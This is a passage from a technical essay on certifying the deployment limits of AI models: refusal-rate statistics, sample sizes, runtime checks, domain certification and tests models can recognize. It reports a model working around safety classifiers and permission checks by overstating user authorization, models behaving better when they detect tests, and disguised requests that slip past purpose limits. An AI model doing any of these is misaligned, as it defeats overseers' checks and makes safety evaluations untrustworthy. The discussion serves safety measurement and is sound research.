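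The study can't show how many of the 71 points come from each cause. People who haven't seen the replies could use a written policy to label every scenario, and the comparison could then use only the requests they agree a model should refuse. No human has yet checked the judge model's scores, although a second judge model agreed with the first on compliance in 95% of a sample of 140.

Bugaud also ran the scenarios on five commercial models through GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. Average compliance was 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, 9.0% for GPT-5.2 and 12.6% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.2's compliance varied by subject, with a rate of 40.4% for scientific fraud and 3.8% for surveillance. These results are for the Copilot product, which adds its own instructions and filters that may have caused some of the refusals.

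### Why a stated purpose is a weak limit

A deployer can improve a model's safety behavior by describing its job well. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) gave models a clinician-written protocol for messages about suicidal thoughts. The protocol lowered the risk of their replies in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the models that had refused most also refused less. When Llama-3.1-8B was told only what kind of message it had received, its refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but its replies became riskier.

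Keeping a model within its job is more difficult. *OffTopicEval* gave 20 open models 21 narrow roles, such as bank helper, and told them to refuse everything else. It then tested them with 3,351 plainly off-topic exam questions and a disguised version of each, which another model had rewritten to look like part of the job.

In the paper's results, three large models missed 12.24% of the plain requests and about 83% of the disguised ones, a drop of 70.72 percentage points in their refusal rate. The paper's introduction attributes the figures to models in general and mistakenly gives 70.72% as the share of disguised requests they missed. The 12 models in the main English comparison missed an average of 30% of plain requests and 74% of disguised ones. The best commercial models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused at least 95% of both kinds. GPT-5 refused 98% of the plain requests but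 only 63% of the disguised ones.

A banking assistant that answers a chemistry exam question usually harms nobody, but off-topic answers matter when a safety claim assumes that the model will stay on its subject. Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests when it has no assigned purpose. If assigning it a purpose blocks 26% of disguised requests, regardless of how harmful they are, its compliance rate is still 7.4%.

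The deployer's stated purpose is a weak safeguard because it is text in the same input as the user's message, and the model has to weigh the two again for every request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command for conflicting instructions, but writing it down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. If the model misjudges a request, nothing else in the system stops the answer.

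Answering one off-topic request can also make a model less likely to refuse later ones. After Llama-3.3-70B, acting as a human resources assistant, answered a single disguised off-topic question, its refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% on plain off-topic requests and from 68.9% to 2.8% on disguised ones. A tester who measures only responses to first messages would miss this drop.

Some models do better when a sentence after the user's message tells them to focus on the system prompt. This raised Llama-3.3-70B's refusal of disguised requests from 4.2% to 85.4% across all the roles, and it still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. For Gemma-3-27B, refusal rose from 18.2% to 69.3%, but acceptance of legitimate requests fell from 73.7% to 37.1%. Like the ethical system prompt in the workplace tests, the reminder changes the measured rates but doesn't enforce anything. Unless separate software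 blocks off-topic requests, the safety test has to include harmful requests that fall outside the model's job.

### Subject areas in the regression

If a bank's assistant handles loans, card fraud and tax forms, those three subjects are the whole of its job. Each should have a fixed effect and its own upper bound, with random effects for the prompts within it. A general chatbot will receive questions on subjects that nobody listed. Its testers can treat the subjects they tried as a sample from a wider set:

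log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + d_k + u_i,

where u_i is the random effect of prompt i and d_k, the effect of subject k, comes from a normal distribution centered on zero.

Bugaud's rates vary so much between subjects that they are a poor guide to the rate in a new one. On the log-odds scale, the seven rates have a mean of −0.38 and a standard deviation of 1.30. If the seven subjects were a random sample, the 95% interval would be 17% to 69% for the rate in a typical subject and 2% to 95% for the rate in an eighth subject. With 50 subjects and the same spread, the interval for a typical subject would narrow to 32% to 50%, but the interval for the next subject would still be 5% to 90%.

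Bugaud picked the seven subjects to differ from one another, not at random, and does not claim that a new subject would fall within their range. An analysis should therefore treat them as fixed effects, and any claim based on them covers only those seven.

The choice between fixed and random effects also applies to personas. A hospital that deploys only Nora needs a fixed effect for Nora, while a platform whose customers write their own personas needs a random effect, estimated from a sample of those personas. Li and colleagues' 25 profiles wouldn't be a suitable sample, because the researchers designed most of them to be extreme.

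## Turning estimated rates into a boundary

After estimating the harmful compliance rate for each condition, testers have to decide which conditions to approve. Approving every condition whose estimate falls below the tolerance is too lenient. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) chose a cutoff for each language so that an AI system's accepted decisions would be wrong at most 5% of the time. When the cutoffs only just met that target in the data used to set them, the error rate on held-out data exceeded 5% in about half the cases.

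A safer procedure has four steps:

1. Set the tolerance before seeing any results. An operator who expects 50,000 harmful requests a year and can accept at most 500 failures needs a tolerance of 1%.
2. Compute an upper confidence bound on the failure rate in each condition.
3. Approve the conditions whose upper bound is below the tolerance. If the lower bound is above the tolerance, the condition has failed. Anything in between is undecided and stays outside the envelope until more trials settle it.
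4. Test the approved conditions on new prompts.

The last step needs prompts that played no part in the first three. For this reason, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses separate data for designing the guardrail, for computing bounds and choosing a version, and for the final evaluation. Suppose testers approve 40 conditions at a tolerance of 1% and try 50 new prompts in each. If all 40 rates are below 1%, the chance of 29 or more failures in the 2,000 trials is about 3%. That many failures would be good evidence that at least one approval was wrong, but wouldn't show which.

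### Trials without a failure

The usual exact bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the highest failure rate at which a result this good or better would still have a 5% chance. With no failures in n independent trials, the bound U satisfies

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05,

so the number of trials needed for a tolerance τ is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − τ), rounded up.

This gives 299 trials for a tolerance of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that existing benchmarks are large enough to support claims at the 1% tolerance. AdvBench, for example, has 520 harmful prompts, and a model that fails on none of them has an upper bound of 0.57% on its failure rate.

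Each failure raises the number of trials required. At a tolerance of 1%, one failure requires 473 trials, two require 628 and five require 1,049. As *CORE-RL* (2026) notes, the requirement grows rapidly as the observed rate approaches the tolerance. At an observed rate of 0.8%, it is about 7,000 trials. The same sample size can therefore be enough to settle one condition but not another. With 500 labels per language, one system in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* met the certification standard in every random split of the data for English, but in only 12% of splits for Khmer.

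A test that permits no failures also rejects many acceptable models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the tolerance, completes 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time, and a model with a rate of 0.1% does so only 74% of the time. Testers who expect a few failures should plan a larger test and set the number of failures it permits before testing begins.

### A claim about 120 conditions

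Six languages, four context lengths and five subject areas make 120 conditions. If the true rate were 1% in all of them, a 299-trial test of each would wrongly approve about six. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% risk of error among the conditions, so each gets 0.05/120, or about 0.04%. The zero-failure requirement becomes

n = ln(0.05/120) / ln(0.99) = 775 trials after rounding up,

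or 93,000 in all, compared with 35,880 without the correction.

The extra trials allow a stronger guarantee. *StreamLTT* (2026) states it for choosing among decision policies, as at least a 95% chance that every approved option is safe. An operator can then choose any approved condition, for any reason, without weakening the guarantee.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (2026) discusses two alternatives to Bonferroni. Holm's method first tests the condition with the strongest evidence at 0.05/120, then the next at 0.05/119, and so on until one fails. It never approves fewer conditions than Bonferroni. In fixed-sequence testing, testers order the conditions before seeing the data and test each at the full 5%, but must stop at the first that fails. Each condition then needs only 299 trials, but if the third fails, it and the 117 after it stay outside the envelope. This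 method suits context lengths within one language, which have a natural order from short to long.

All these figures assume independent trials. If testers write m variants of each prompt and the outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, they need more trials by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

which statisticians call the design effect. Ten variants with a correlation of 0.1 give a factor of 1.9. The 775 trials become 1,473, and the total rises from 93,000 to about 177,000. With 25 variants the factor is 3.4 and the total is about 316,000.

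Correlations in real tests can be much higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied when models name individuals, collected 20 replies to each of 120 prompts. Replies to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 replies gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) built maintenance questions from rules, about 45 per rule, and found a correlation near 0.9 between results on questions from the same rule. Accounting for this correlation widened the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

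A test without failures can't be used to estimate ρ, since every outcome is the same. Testers have to take a value for ρ from earlier tests or, better, use 775 unrelated prompts with one reply each.

### Bounds from the regression

Because a regression pools results across conditions, it can give tighter bounds. The bound for a condition, in log-odds, is

estimated log-odds + z × standard error,

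where z is 1.645 for a single 95% bound. (The estimate has to be for the average over prompts, since the typical prompt's rate is lower.)

Suppose the true rate is 0.4% in each of the 120 conditions and testers run 100 trials in each. Analyzed separately, even a condition with no failures has an upper bound of 3.0%, so none meets a tolerance of 1%. A regression with a separate effect for each language, length and subject, but no interactions, estimates only 13 coefficients from all 12,000 trials, which contain about 48 failures. Its upper bound for each condition is about 0.9%, so all 120 meet the tolerance. Making all 120 bounds hold at once raises z to 3.34 and the required number of trials to about 43,000, still less than half of the 93,000. These rough figures ignore differences among prompts.

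The regression needs fewer trials because it assumes that topic, language and length don't interact. Suppose one condition, fraud requests in Hindi at 64,000 tokens, has a true failure rate of 5%. Its 100 trials produce about five failures, but the regression attributes them partly to Hindi, partly to fraud and partly to length. It estimates a failure rate of about 1.1% for this condition, with an upper bound of 2.1%, less than half the true rate. The condition would therefore be approved at a tolerance of 3%, even though its own results, five failures in 100 trials, give an upper bound of about 10%.

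Luettgau and colleagues say that a multilevel model needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything at once. Partial pooling does reduce the effect of lucky results in small samples, but it doesn't guarantee a 95% chance that every approved condition is safe. A Bayesian tester can calculate that chance by drawing many sets of rates from the fitted model and finding the share of draws in which every approved condition's rate is below the tolerance. The result depends on the prior and on which interactions the model includes.

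For a high-stakes claim, testers could use the regression to find promising conditions and then calculate a separate bound for each. If that is impractical, they should at least publish the bounds with and without the regression, as they would with and without a prior.

### Combinations and lengths without data

The regression returns a rate even for combinations nobody tested. If testers tried Hindi and tools only separately, its prediction for the two together assumes no interaction between them. The prediction is a good guide to what to test next, but the combination stays outside the envelope until somebody tests it.

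Extending the approved range past the longest length tested is riskier still. Suppose a model fails on 0.5% of harmful requests at 64,000 tokens, the longest length tested, and its log-odds of failure have risen by 0.2 with each doubling of length. A million tokens is about four more doublings. If the trend continues, the failure rate there will be 1.1%. If the slope steepens to 1.0 per doubling beyond 64,000 tokens, the rate will be about 21%. Both curves fit the existing data equally well, but the regression's confidence interval doesn't cover the second because it is calculated on the assumption that the slope stays constant. The approved range should therefore end at the longest length tested.

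Claims about repeated attempts have a similar limit. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that a test with n replies per prompt cannot fully determine the chance of at least one success in more than n attempts, however many prompts it includes. Suppose a test with one reply per prompt finds a 1% failure rate. If 1% of the prompts always get through and the others never do, a user who tries one of the prompts ten times has a 1% chance of success. If every prompt gets through 1% of the time, the chance is 9.6%. A fitted curve will give a value between the two, but the form of the curve determines which value.

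### Spending trials near the limit

Once a few trials have shown that a condition fails 30% of the time, hundreds more tell an operator little. Adaptive sampling moves those trials to conditions whose rates may be on either side of the tolerance. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), which tests automatic controllers for industrial processes, gives each candidate condition x a score and tests those with high scores. In simplified notation, the score is

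−|μ(x) − h| + β × σ(x) + γ × w(x).

Here μ is the predicted safety score and h is the limit, so the first term favors conditions near the limit. σ is the prediction's uncertainty, w measures how much the condition matters to the deployment decision, and β and γ set the weights. The method assumes that safety changes smoothly between neighboring conditions, which is more plausible for context length than for language. A tester could therefore search over context lengths separately for each language, for example by trying 16,000 tokens after a pass at 4,000 and a failure at 64,000.

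Testing only near the known boundary can miss other parts of it. In the simulations reported in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026), two methods of this kind missed whole regions of the boundary and located it less accurately than random sampling did. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) guards against this by choosing a fixed share of its tests at random. Safety testers could do the same, since a model might fail under conditions that everyone expected to be easy.

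Adaptive testing also biases simple estimates. Suppose 90% of harmful traffic arrives in conditions with a 0.5% failure rate and 10% in conditions with a 2% rate. The overall rate is 0.65%. If testers spend 80% of their trials on the second group because it is near the limit, the raw failure rate is 1.7%. Weighting each condition's failure rate by its share of traffic corrects this.

Stopping when the result is favorable causes a bias in the other direction, and weighting cannot correct it. For example, a tester might check the bound after 299, 473, 628, 773 and 913 trials and stop as soon as it is below 1%. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing each check, but about a 12% chance of passing at least one.

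*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* proposes stopping once the estimate is stable, which it found usually took 20 to 50 replies per prompt. A stable estimate can still be a weak guarantee. Fifty replies without a failure give a stable estimate of zero for that prompt, but the upper bound on its failure rate is still 5.8%.

Some bounds stay valid however often the tester checks them. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) tried one such bound on simulated data with a true error rate of 10% and 200 trials. It averaged 15.6%, somewhat looser than the exact bound's 14.3%. A simpler approach is to use the adaptive trials only to find the boundary, then run a new fixed-size test in each condition that looks acceptable.

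### Failures at the scale of deployment

A failure rate of 0.01% means 1,000 failures over 10 million harmful requests. To support a claim that the rate in a single condition is no higher than that, an evaluator needs 29,956 trials without a failure. Making the claim for all 120 conditions at once would take about 9.3 million trials in total.

Kaur measures the same difficulty by how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose they are unsure whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. Seeing no failures in 520 prompts shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot shift the odds between a rate and half that rate by a factor of two if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for larger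 benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

One option is to make failures more common during the test and correct for it afterward. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed that testing one reply per request can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once using its most likely words. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary randomness, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

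To avoid collecting 10,000 replies, they altered the model's activations to make it less safe and sampled from the altered version. Each harmful reply then counts with the weight

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model.

A failing reply that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. Using this technique, called importance sampling, the researchers estimated failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. The technique requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single-turn requests to models that do not reason before answering.

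Each estimate also applies only to the exact wording tested. Rewording a request without trying to disguise it often changed the rate by orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated rate rose from about 1 in a million to 19%.

### Forecasts from smaller samples

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst prompt in a large deployment from a small test. For each prompt, they measured the probability p of a harmful output, even if the model never actually produced one, and converted it to a score:

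ψ = −log(−log p).

Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is roughly linear in ψ. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. From 1,000 prompts, for example, they could estimate the score that one prompt in 90,000 would exceed.

The method was tested on prompts that a model wrote to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances. Forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from an alternative method, which assumed a normal distribution of scores, were too low 72% of the time. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times as large as the tests, and both used the same kind of prompts.

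The method did worse on prompts from real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) measured the probability that a model's reply to a user message marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all 11 models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. A forecast can fail when a deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the small test missed, because the line then describes only the common kinds.

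Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst cases follow the line more closely. On the toxic messages, a version of this training designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. However, the training produces a new model, so its developer would have to check whether the earlier test results still apply.

The extrapolation can be unreliable even when the fit to the small sample is good. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated how heavy the tail of toxicity scores was, with and without noise added to a model's inputs. With 2,000 prompts per condition, the two estimates differed by 0.28, and both passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

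Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case on unseen prompts, and their forecasts were close. But they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so versions of the same request could be in both parts, which made the test easier.

Developers with real traffic can forecast overall rates instead of worst cases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) by taking conversations with an earlier model and having the new one write the next reply. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using a browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were not significantly better than assuming its rates would match the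 previous model's, though they were better for most behaviors whose rates changed substantially. Williams and colleagues add that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

With errors this large, a forecast is more useful for excluding conditions than for approving them. If the tolerance is 0.01%, a forecast of 1% means the condition needs more work. A forecast of 0.005% is within the tolerance, but if it is too low by a factor of two, the true rate is at the limit.

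### Severity and over-refusal

In a simple count of failures, a rude joke counts the same as working instructions for a weapon. A developer can instead weight each kind of failure by severity and limit the weighted total. If severe failures count 100 times as much as mild ones, a condition with a 0.1% rate of severe failures has a weighted total ten times as high as one with a 1% rate of mild failures. But a limit on the total also lets a developer offset more severe failures by reducing mild ones. Separate limits for each kind prevent this, for example 1% for mild failures and 0.01% for severe ones, although the stricter limit again requires enormous sample sizes. For the worst outcomes, removing the tool that makes them possible may be more convincing than any number of trials.

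A limit can also apply to the average severity of the worst cases. Abhishek and colleagues suggest approving only models whose mean risk score on the worst 5% of prompts is below a set limit. A limit of 4 on their scale would approve five of their 11 models, but four of those score between 3.5 and 3.9. Since they could not reliably distinguish some models with neighboring scores, a model should be approved only if the upper end of the interval around its score is below the limit, as with a rate.

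Each condition must also meet the limit on over-refusal. Requiring a condition to pass both tests doesn't call for a further correction, because a wrong approval happens only if at least one rate is too high and the test of that rate misses it. But the two limits together may leave nothing to approve. Suppose an operator can set a safety filter to three levels and allows 1% harmful compliance and 5% over-refusal:

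| Filter | Upper bound, harmful compliance | Upper bound, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2.4% | 3% |
| Medium | 1.3% | 7% |
| Strict | 0.8% | 15% |

No setting meets both limits. If the tests were small, more trials might lower the upper bounds enough for a setting to pass. If the lower bound on over-refusal at the strict setting is above 5%, more trials at that setting won't help. A procedure for drawing an envelope must be able to return an empty set. *SAFER* (2025), for example, abstains when its error bound stays above the target even at the largest sampling budget. When the set is empty, the operator can look for a better model or filter, or argue openly for a different tolerance and test it on new data. Simply raising the tolerance to 1.3% after seeing the table would make it meaningless.

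## Certifying, enforcing and renewing the limits

Suppose the hospital has tested its assistant, Nora, and found a set of conditions that meets its tolerance. The people who run Nora next year may never have met the testers, so they need a written statement precise enough to show whether a given conversation falls inside the limits. An invented one might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model version 4.2 of October 3, 2026; safety filter 1.7; scaffold 3.1 |
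| System prompt | Nora prompt, version 12, without changes |
| Tools | Can search the staff directory; can email staff after the user approves each message |
| Language | English throughout or Spanish throughout, including retrieved pages and replies |
| Context | Up to 16,000 tokens in total and up to 10 turns |
| Outcome | Harmful compliance and over-refusal under hospital policy, version 6 |
| Tolerance | Harmful compliance below 1% and over-refusal below 5% in every condition |
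| Confidence | 95% for all 12 tested conditions together |
| Evidence per condition | No failures in 546 harmful requests; at most 30 refusals of 1,000 harmless ones |
| Excluded | Everything not listed, including images, code execution and deliberate attacks |
| Expiry | April 1, 2027, or any change to the system, prompt or tools |

The 12 conditions combine the two languages, three context lengths, and conversations of either one turn or ten. For a five-turn conversation, the statement relies on the assumption that nothing unusual happens between one turn and ten.

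The model's name alone would not identify the system. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable adds strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. A harmful-compliance rate measured on one therefore does not apply to the other. The certificate has an expiry date because users and their questions change even when the software stays the same.

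### Checking the condition while the system runs

Software in front of the model can count tokens and turns, identify the language with a classifier, and check that the version, system prompt and tool list exactly match the statement. It has to repeat these checks at every turn and after every tool result, because a conversation that starts inside the limits can leave them when the user pastes in a long contract or the model opens a page in Portuguese.

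When a conversation is outside the limits, the software can do one of four things:

- It can block the request and tell the user why.
- It can restrict the system, for example by removing the email tool or asking the user to start a new conversation.
- It can hand the conversation to a person, if one is available.
- It can fall back to another model or a simpler program.

Restricting a model or falling back to another is only safe if somebody has tested the result. Removing the email tool changes the prompt, so Nora without email is a separate condition to test. A fallback model that nobody has tested in Portuguese is no improvement on Nora.

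Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a fallback in a public product. When a query to Fable 5 involved certain topics, including some in cybersecurity, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic set the trigger cautiously, so it also caught some harmless requests, but it fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A trigger based on language or length instead of topic would work the same way.

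Errors in the check use up part of the tolerance. Suppose 5% of harmful requests arrive in excluded languages, the classifier misses 10% of those, and the model complies with 20% of the ones that get through. The misses add

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.1%

to the overall harmful compliance rate, a tenth of Nora's tolerance. If users learned how to fool the classifier, they would add much more.

The check should also be somewhere the model cannot change it, because a check doesn't enforce a limit if the model can get around it while trying to be helpful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the company's internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. The model was trying to finish the user's task, and this and similar behavior occurred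 in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

### Domain certification

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, wanted a limit that would hold even against prompts that nobody had thought of. Their method, VALID, pairs a capable model L with a much smaller guide model G, which they train only on text about the permitted subject. For a prompt x, it works as follows:

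1. L writes a reply y, which is N tokens long.
2. The software computes L(y|x), the probability of L writing exactly that reply to that prompt, and G(y), the probability of the guide writing it without seeing the prompt.
3. The software returns the reply only if L(y|x) / G(y) is at most 2^(kN), where k sets how strict the check is.
4. Otherwise L tries again, up to T attempts in total, after which the system declines to answer.

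The proof is short. A reply can get out only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and L writes it on any one attempt with probability L(y|x). The chance that the system returns y is therefore at most

T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The bound does not depend on the prompt, so rewording the prompt cannot raise it. Suppose an off-topic reply has 20 tokens and the guide gives each a probability of 1 in 1,000. Then G(y) is 10⁻⁶⁰, and with k = 5 and one attempt the bound is about 10⁻³⁰.

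Emde and colleagues use an example to suggest how strict the bound should be. A system that handles 10 requests a second handles about 315 million a year. They say that if its operator can accept one off-topic reply a year, the bound should be about one in a billion.

The bound applies to only one exact reply, so that target is less reassuring than it sounds. If there are a million ways to word an off-topic answer and each has a limit of one in a billion, together they could still appear in 0.1% of replies, or about 315,000 times a year. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot add up the bounds for all forbidden replies, and instead report the highest bound in a finite sample of off-topic text.

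VALID was tested on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. When k was set so that the check wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic text, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the off-topic samples. For medical questions, a bound of 10⁻⁵ on every off-topic sample required rejecting 15% of on-topic answers. The system's score on a medical benchmark was 73.4% without the check, 66.7% with a bound of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰.

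Because the guide isn't given the question, it can approve an answer that only happens to fit the topic. A tax assistant's guide would accept "Once a year" as an answer to how often to shower, because the same words could answer a question about tax returns. The guide models were also small and captured little of a sentence's meaning, so they can rate a sentence and its opposite as equally acceptable. In a hospital, VALID could make it very unlikely that Nora writes any particular essay on tax fraud, but it might let through a dangerous drug dose written in fluent medical prose.

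### The Agent Operational Envelope

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a certificate that is closer to the hospital's statement. Its Agent Operational Envelope lists an agent's permitted actions, subject areas, mandatory safety rules, applicable regulations and level of autonomy. In the paper's example, a compliance agent at a financial company may flag suspicious transactions and file reports, but may not approve loans and must never tell customers that it has reported them. Because this envelope describes what an agent may do, it is closer to an operational design domain than to a measured envelope. Its five parts do not include language or context length.

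A Trust Certificate records this envelope, the test scenarios, the results, the verdict and the date. A digital signature ties the certificate to the agent's code, the model version and the version of the ontology, a structured database of rules and concepts that software uses to generate the scenarios. Changing any of the three voids the certificate, which also expires after a set time. An agent that passes at least 95% of the scenarios can go into use, one that passes between 80% and 95% needs a person's approval, and the system blocks any agent that scores lower.

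The thresholds are loose for a safety claim, and they apply to the observed pass rate without a confidence bound. An agent that passes 29 of 30 scenarios would qualify at 96.7%, although the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 15%. A miscalculated business metric counts as much as a leaked report. Tuan and Sanyal call the thresholds illustrative and say that nobody has calibrated them against incidents in real use.

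A valid certificate would prove that a specific version of an agent got certain results on a given set of scenarios. Whether those results predict the agent's behavior depends on the scenarios, which Tuan and Sanyal made the main subject of their tests. They generated 1,800 scenarios for finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam, and checked them against 125 regulatory requirements. Scenarios from the ontology covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 45% for a prompt with unstructured excerpts from the ontology, 41% for a plain prompt and 33.1% for invented user personas. The ontology's lead over the two prompts could be chance.

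The pilot fell short of the paper's own standard for a certificate, which is 95% coverage, and no agent reached the pass rate for approval. The ontology's scenarios caught 40% of 25 planted faults when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the scenarios, and 51% and 56% when two other models did. The simulation software and the gate that would block uncertified agents are still designs. The paper discloses that Tuan founded the company whose platform it evaluates. Independent testers have not yet repeated the work.

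### Guarantees in layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* starts from the observation that the information needed for safety arrives at different times. When a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms, software can check the plan against the rules immediately, but nobody knows yet whether a room will be closed or a resident will step into the corridor. The paper therefore proposes one layer to check the plan, a second to check the surroundings before the robot acts, and a third to control its movements.

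Each layer has a contract: if its assumption is true, its guarantee holds with probability p. The guarantee of one layer supplies the assumption of the next. If each guarantee holds 99% of the time, the chance that all three hold is at least

0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 97%,

even if the failures are related. The exact figure is a product: the probability that the first guarantee holds, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given both.

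The paper also gives a supposedly tighter lower bound, which adds the probability of each pair of layers failing together. This bound is wrong if all three layers can fail at once. Suppose one fault makes all three fail in 10% of runs, and they otherwise never fail. The formula gives 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 + 0.3 = 100%, but the true figure is 90%. The formula should also subtract the probability of a triple failure. This omission matters most when the same language model runs every layer.

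The paper reports no experiments, and its numbers are illustrative. It treats the model as fixed and leaves open how to estimate the probabilities from an agent's runs, where each step depends on earlier ones. Its advice is still useful for Nora. The system should restrict the plan or hand control to a person when the surroundings are outside the tested domain, and even inside the domain it can limit the tools and the number of steps before the next check.

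### When the users change

Inside the envelope, a shift in traffic from English to Spanish cannot push the overall failure rate above the tolerance, because the rates for both languages are below it. But the rate within a single condition can rise above the tolerance if the mix of requests in that condition changes. Suppose 80% of the harmful Spanish requests in the test were crude, with a failure rate of 0.2%, and 20% were subtle, with a rate of 3%. The average is 0.76%, inside the 1% tolerance. If the real mix becomes half and half, the average rises to 1.6%, and none of Nora's runtime checks would detect the change.

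An operator can draw new test prompts from recent traffic at each renewal, and sooner if the subjects or wording drift. The operator can also include subtlety as a covariate if software or people can label it reliably.

A related danger is a covariate that nobody measured. Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial run in which an agent checked new customers at a Vietnamese bank. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Few testers would include accents in names in their list of conditions.

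Testers can guard against this by sampling real requests at random instead of writing every prompt themselves. A random sample includes accents, misspellings and other features roughly as often as they occur, even if nobody thought to list them. It will still miss rare features. When a failure occurs, somebody has to read it, look for a feature it shares with other failures, and either add that feature to the tests or exclude it.

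### Models that recognize a test

A model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test will fail less often in testing than in use. Suppose a model recognizes 60% of the test prompts as tests and complies with 0.2% of those, but complies with 2% of the rest. Its measured failure rate is 0.92%. If it almost never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in use is close to 2%, which exceeds a tolerance of 1% even though the test result was within it. Adding more prompts of the same kind would make the 0.92% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the rate in use.

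Current models can often tell tests from real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models read transcripts from a set of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and answer questions about which kind each was. A randomly chosen test transcript got a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one 76% of the time for the weakest models and 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 50% by chance. Among the commercial models, the newest from each developer did best.

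These figures show what models can do when asked. They do not show how often a model recognizes a test unprompted, or whether it then behaves differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of internal activity that come closer to answering the first question. They suggested test recognition in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai.

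The evidence on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which strengthening or weakening a model's sense of being tested changed its safety behavior, though the size and direction of the change varied by model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize that it was being evaluated.

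Reading a model's reasoning is only a partial check for test awareness. Anthropic reports significant rates of it in Claude Mythos 5 and notes that the model does not always put it into words. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Testers can make tests more realistic by, for example, having the new model continue real conversations, as OpenAI did in its forecasts. This helps but doesn't remove every sign of a test. Li and colleagues found that every judging model rated transcripts by Claude models as more like real use, even after the judging model had rewritten the end of the conversation. Testers with access to a model's activations can also suppress those that represent being tested and see whether the failure rate rises. If it does, the higher rate is safer to compare with the tolerance.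 After release, the operator can compare the failure rate in sampled real traffic with the rate in the test.

### Updates

If the model or scaffold changes, the Trust Certificate becomes invalid. After such a change, the three-layer paper allows the contracts to stay but requires new estimates of every probability. Either rule creates a lot of work if a supplier updates its model every few weeks.

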